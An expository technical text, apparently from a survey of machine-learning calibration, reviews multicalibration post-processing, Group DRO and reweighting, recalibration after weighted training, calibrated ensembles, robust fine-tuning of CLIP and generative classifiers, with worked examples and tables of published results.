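Many models are already close to multicalibrated. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran about 40,000 experiments with ten kinds of model on eight datasets. They defined groups by one or more features, such as people over 40 with a college education, and measured calibration error in the worst group. Models that were calibrated overall were often calibrated within the groups too. On tabular data, neural networks and random forests did not benefit from multicalibration post-processing.

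Naive Bayes, which is often badly calibrated, did benefit, but isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement without using the groups.

| Naive Bayes model | Worst-group calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No post-processing | 0.287 | 71.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.122 | 83.1% |
| Multicalibration post-processing | 0.104 | 83.5% |

Post-processing helped more on images and text, where it improved on standard training for most of the neural networks tested. However, it sometimes lowered overall accuracy.

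The correction algorithm suggests why large networks need little correction. Each correction lowers the squared error and makes the model slightly more complex, so if a slightly larger network couldn't achieve a much lower error, no large calibration violations remain. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument, which resembles Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt's result that training with a low enough loss produces calibration within groups.

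Post-processing also has drawbacks. It works best with labelled data held out from training, and Hansen and colleagues let the models without post-processing train on those data instead. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that the algorithms also round the model's predictions to a limited set of values at every step, which can discard useful differences between cases.

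Futami and Ishida find the same pattern with a method that needs fewer labels. Suppose a hospital records confirmed cases of a disease but never confirms that anyone is healthy. It can still check the classifier's scores. If 20% of all patients are ill, and patients over 70 with a score of 0.30 make up 10% of the confirmed cases and 5% of all patients, then 0.20 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 40% of this group are ill, so their scores are 10 percentage points too low.

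In tests on four tabular datasets, post-processing did not always help models trained with full labels, partly because their errors within groups were already small. Models trained on incomplete labels started with larger errors, so post-processing could improve them more. The method requires knowing the overall share of positive cases, which may be unknown after a shift. If the hospital believed that 15% of patients were ill, it would estimate a frequency of 0.15 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 30% for the older patients and conclude that their scores were correct.

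## Does training against spurious features improve calibration?

Training against a spurious feature can improve calibration in groups where the feature is misleading, but it can worsen calibration on source data. In the worst group of Waterbirds, ECE was 32% with standard training and 10% with Group DRO. On online comments that mention no social group, Group DRO raised ECE from 1% to 12%. Methods like Group DRO train the model as if rare groups were common, so its probabilities fit a different distribution from the source. Recalibrating on source data can then undo part of the correction.

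### Group reweighting and Group DRO

Group reweighting weights each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so every group has the same total weight. With N examples in G groups, an example from a group of n_g examples gets a weight of N / (G · n_g). In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4, and each of the 3,498 images in the largest group gets 0.34.

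Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL_g) after each training batch, where L_g is the group's current loss and η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the model on the weighted loss. With η = 0.001, if one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's for 1,000 batches, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7.

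Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard* that minimising the loss on the worst group is the same as minimising it on the worst possible mixture of groups. Both methods therefore train the model for group proportions that differ from those in the source data.

### What a model learns from a weighted loss

Suppose a share p of the cases with input x are positive, and training gives positives a weight of w_1 and negatives a weight of w_0. If the model outputs q, its expected weighted log loss on these cases is

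−w_1 p ln q − w_0 (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives w_1 p / q = w_0 (1 − p) / (1 − q), so

q / (1 − q) = (w_1 / w_0) · p / (1 − p)

The model learns the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the weights. If positives are weighted 9 to 1, a true probability of 0.1 has odds of 1/9, so the model learns odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. This is the correct probability in a distribution where positives are nine times as common relative to negatives. Weighting therefore has the same effect as the prior correction for label shift.

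Group weights can also remove a shortcut. In the two-feature example, giving the four groups equal weight applies the earlier prior correction for each drain group during training. The model then doesn't use the drain, and it outputs 0.75 for patients with the sign and 0.25 for those without. Group DRO would reach the same weights, because the four groups are equally hard to classify when the model doesn't use the drain.

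This model is calibrated on the source data as a whole, but not within the drain groups. Among source patients with a drain, the model gives those with the sign a 75% probability of illness, but 96% of them are ill. It gives those without the sign a 25% probability, but 75% of them are ill. The average gap is 30 percentage points. At a hospital where drains carry no information, the gap is zero.

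The derivation assumes unlimited data. A large network can often reach near-zero loss on every training example, and then the example weights hardly matter. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned networks for longer than usual, weighting examples so that each class counted equally. On CelebA and a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose, then collapsed to about the level without weighting. They believe the networks overfitted to the few heavily weighted examples. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA, but it reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it also discarded most of the rare landbirds on water.

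### When recalibration undoes the correction

Suppose 10% of patients are ill, there is no shortcut, and the sign appears in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. An analyst trains a model with ill patients weighted 9 to 1, then recalibrates it on ordinary source data.

| Patient has | Ill in source data | Weighted model | After Platt scaling | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
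| Sign | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| No sign | 3.6% | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.25 |

Platt scaling fits an intercept of −ln 9, which exactly cancels the weighting. At a threshold of 0.5, the weighted model detects 75% of the ill patients before Platt scaling and none after it. Temperature scaling doesn't change any decisions at that threshold.

In this example the fitted temperature is exactly 1, even though the predicted probabilities of illness are off by 30 percentage points on average. The model is 75% confident in every prediction and right 75% of the time, so its confidence-based ECE is zero. It is too confident when it predicts illness and not confident enough when it predicts health, and the two errors cancel.

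Platt scaling gives correct probabilities for the source data here. The weights made the model favor catching ill patients, and the decision-maker can get the same effect by changing the threshold. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the recalibrated model leads to the same decisions as the weighted model with a threshold of 0.5. Using the weighted model with a threshold of 0.1 would count the preference for catching ill patients twice, and the clinic would treat everyone.

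A shortcut correction is harder to reverse this way. In the two-feature example, Platt scaling fitted on all the source data leaves the reweighted model unchanged, because the model is already calibrated on that data. Separate calibrators for patients with and without a drain would add ln 9 to the log-odds of one group and subtract it from the other, fully restoring the shortcut.

Results on CelebA suggest that Group DRO already makes much of the change that an intercept could. Choosing one scaling factor per class raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points for Seo and Han's standard model, but only from 88.4% to 89.7% for Group DRO. Yang and colleagues also found that, on datasets with spurious correlations, balanced data improved worst-group accuracy when they used it to train the final classifier, but not when they used it only to learn the features. A later calibrator acts on that classifier's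 output, so it can easily reverse such a change.

### Calibration of robustly trained models

Direct measurements are scarce because most studies of spurious features report only accuracy. The clearest comparison is in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which measured ECE for models that Jones and colleagues had trained. The table gives ECE in the worst group, before and after temperature scaling on source data.

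| Dataset | Standard, unadjusted | Standard, scaled | Group DRO, unadjusted | Group DRO, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.8% | 17.7% | 10.4% | 5.5% |
| MultiNLI | 22.7% | 13.2% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Online comments | 30.0% | 23.3% | 9.9% | 6.3% |

Group DRO had a much lower ECE than the standard model on all three datasets, and temperature scaling on source data reduced it further. The advantage came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. After scaling, the standard model had 78% confidence and 60% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, while the Group DRO model had 93% confidence and 88% accuracy.

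Surana's study of toxic comments points the other way. The groups combined the label with the social group that a comment mentioned.

| Training | AUROC | ECE, no group mentioned | ECE, white people mentioned | ECE, Muslims mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.940 | 1.0% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Group reweighting | 0.926 | 2.5% | 25.7% | 11.7% |
| Group DRO | 0.928 | 11.8% | 13.5% | 10.4% |

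Group DRO nearly closed the calibration gap between groups, but mainly by worsening calibration on comments that mentioned no group. Reweighting widened the gap. Both methods made the model rely less on group mentions, since harmless comments that mentioned a group were less likely to rank above toxic comments that mentioned none.

The weighted-loss argument explains only part of this. Group DRO raised the average toxicity probability of harmless comments about white people from 0.21 to 0.25, which is consistent with a shift in the intercept. Reweighting lowered the average to 0.13, but it gave 3.8% of these comments a probability above 0.99, compared with none under standard training. That looks more like overfitting. The fitted temperature was 1.0, as with standard training, so temperature scaling corrected neither problem.

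Abstaining on the least confident comments helped the standard model but raised Group DRO's error rate. Surana concludes that Group DRO breaks the link between confidence and correctness. Group DRO's scores still separated toxic from harmless comments well (AUROC 0.928), so a shifted intercept may partly explain the increase in errors.

The exact figures for Group DRO are doubtful. Surana reports an overall ECE of 13.4%, but overall ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs when all are computed with the same bins. Comments without a group mention made up 91% of the test set and had an ECE of 11.8%, so the rest would have to average about 30%, but the reported values for the eight groups are between 10% and 15%.

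*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) leaves open whether training against spurious features improves calibration. It found that Group DRO improved average group accuracy on most datasets, but usually by less than methods that use explanations of the model's predictions to find and correct the shortcut.

### Averaging a standard and a robust model

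A robust model is often less accurate than a standard one on source data. Kumar and colleagues propose combining the two models instead of choosing between them. They fit a temperature for each model on source validation data so that the model's average confidence matches its accuracy, then average the two models' probabilities. They use no target data.

Across 11 natural shifts, such as new countries or a change from sketches to photographs, the averaged model was the most accurate on both distributions. None of the robust models was trained with Group DRO. For several datasets, the robust model was a pre-trained network with only its last layer trained on the task.

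| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of the two, calibrated first | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Neither the standard nor the robust model was well calibrated on the target data. After calibration on source data, the average ECE across these shifts and three with spurious features was 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones. The method can still work because a correct decision requires only that each model has the right influence relative to the other.

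Kumar and colleagues show this for a simplified version that adds logits. Suppose the classes are equally common, both models are calibrated on source data, and their outputs are independent among cases with the same label. The true log-odds are the sum of the two models' log-odds, z_std + z_rob, so no other way of combining them is more accurate. If a shift weakens both kinds of evidence by the same factor τ, the true log-odds become τ(z_std + z_rob). Both models are then overconfident, but the sum still has the same sign as the true log-odds.

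For example, suppose the standard model gives a case log-odds of 2 and the robust model gives −1. The sum is 1, so the ensemble predicts the positive class with probability 0.73. If τ is 0.5, the true probability is 0.62, so the positive class is still more likely. If the robust model were badly overconfident and gave −3 instead, the sum would be −1 and the ensemble would choose the less likely class. Calibrating both models on source data prevents one from dominating the sum just because its logits are too large.

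The experiments support this explanation. Across all 14 shifts, target accuracy was 74.7% with calibration and 73.1% without it. Choosing the models' weights to maximise source accuracy did worse, at 72.1%, because nothing in the source data favours the robust model.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that the ensemble does at least as well as the robust model if the standard model gives every class the same probability on the target data. The absence of a spurious feature doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, at a hospital where nobody has a drain, a model that relies on drains would confidently call every patient healthy.

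The method fails when the spurious feature reverses. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble's accuracy then lies between the two models' accuracies. On Waterbirds, MultiNLI and the online comments, worst-group accuracy averaged 61% for the standard models, 83% for Group DRO and about 75% for the ensemble. In the two-feature example, adding the log-odds of a drain-only model and a sign-only model exactly reproduces the original shortcut model, which is 50% accurate when drains carry no information.

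### Robust fine-tuning of vision-language models

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, try to improve accuracy and calibration under shift together. They fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. Their method, CaRot, starts from this bound:

target calibration error ≤ source calibration error + d / σ_min + Δ + sampling error

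Here d is the number of features and Δ is the lowest combined error that a single model could have on both distributions. σ_min is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the features, each scaled to a variance of 1. It is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. The same right-hand side bounds a measure of classification error, so Oh and colleagues aim for diverse features and good source calibration.

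The bound assumes covariate shift and that each feature has the same distribution on both datasets, so it doesn't cover a shortcut whose link to the label changes. It is also too loose to guarantee anything. The calibration error in the bound is an average squared difference between probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. But when every variance is 1, the singular values average 1, so σ_min is at most 1 and d / σ_min is at least d.

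It is more useful as motivation for the method. In a simulation where 400 of 1,000 features lost their link to the label, encouraging both properties lowered target ECE from 24.8% to 16.0%.

CaRot adds two terms to the usual loss for matching images and text. One pushes the last layer of the image encoder to produce diverse features. The other, self-distillation, trains the model to match the predictions of a running average of its earlier versions, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows results on ImageNet and average results over five shifted versions of it. LP-FT trains the last layer before the rest of the network, and Lipsum-FT penalises changes in how the model relates images to text.

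| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE | Shifted ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 5.7% | 58.4% | 7.4% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 21.9% | 12.6% |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 5.1% | 59.9% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 4.7% | 62.6% | 7.9% | 9.3% |

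Standard fine-tuning tripled CLIP's ECE under shift, and CaRot avoided nearly all of that increase. However, fitting a temperature on ImageNet removed much of the difference between the methods, cutting standard fine-tuning's ECE under shift by 9 percentage points but raising CaRot's from 7.9% to 9.3%. CaRot was probably underconfident on ImageNet, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, which was the wrong correction for the shifted images.

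Nearly all of CaRot's gain in calibration came from self-distillation. Without either new term, shifted ECE was 18.4%. Adding only the term for diverse features lowered it to 18.0%, while adding only self-distillation lowered it to 7.7%. Raising the weight of self-distillation from 1 to 2 led to the same trade-off seen with textures, lowering shifted ECE from 10.0% to 7.8% but raising ImageNet ECE from 3.9% to 6.3%.

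The benefit also depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, CaRot had an ECE of 17.1% on shifted data, compared with 9.6% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

### Generative classifiers

Another approach is to train a generative classifier, which learns how likely an input is for each class, P(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each class. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this makes the model less prone to relying on shortcuts. An ordinary classifier has little left to learn from most examples once a shortcut classifies them correctly, but a generative one still has to model the rest of the input.

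All the models were trained from scratch, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 79% on Waterbirds, compared with 32% for standard training, and 69% on CelebA, compared with 51%. On online comments, it rose from 53% to 61%, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 80%.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, and one of their arguments shows that accuracy doesn't determine calibration. Mixing the same unrelated distribution into P(x | y) for every class leaves the most likely class unchanged, so accuracy stays the same when the classes are equally common. But the mixing moves the likelihoods closer together, so the model becomes less confident.

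Their text classifier could easily be overconfident, because it adds up log-probabilities over as many as 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Over 512 tokens, an average error of 0.02 per token in favour of one class would add about 10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 20,000. Temperature scaling could reduce this overconfidence, and changing the prior in Bayes' rule could correct for new class frequencies without retraining the model.
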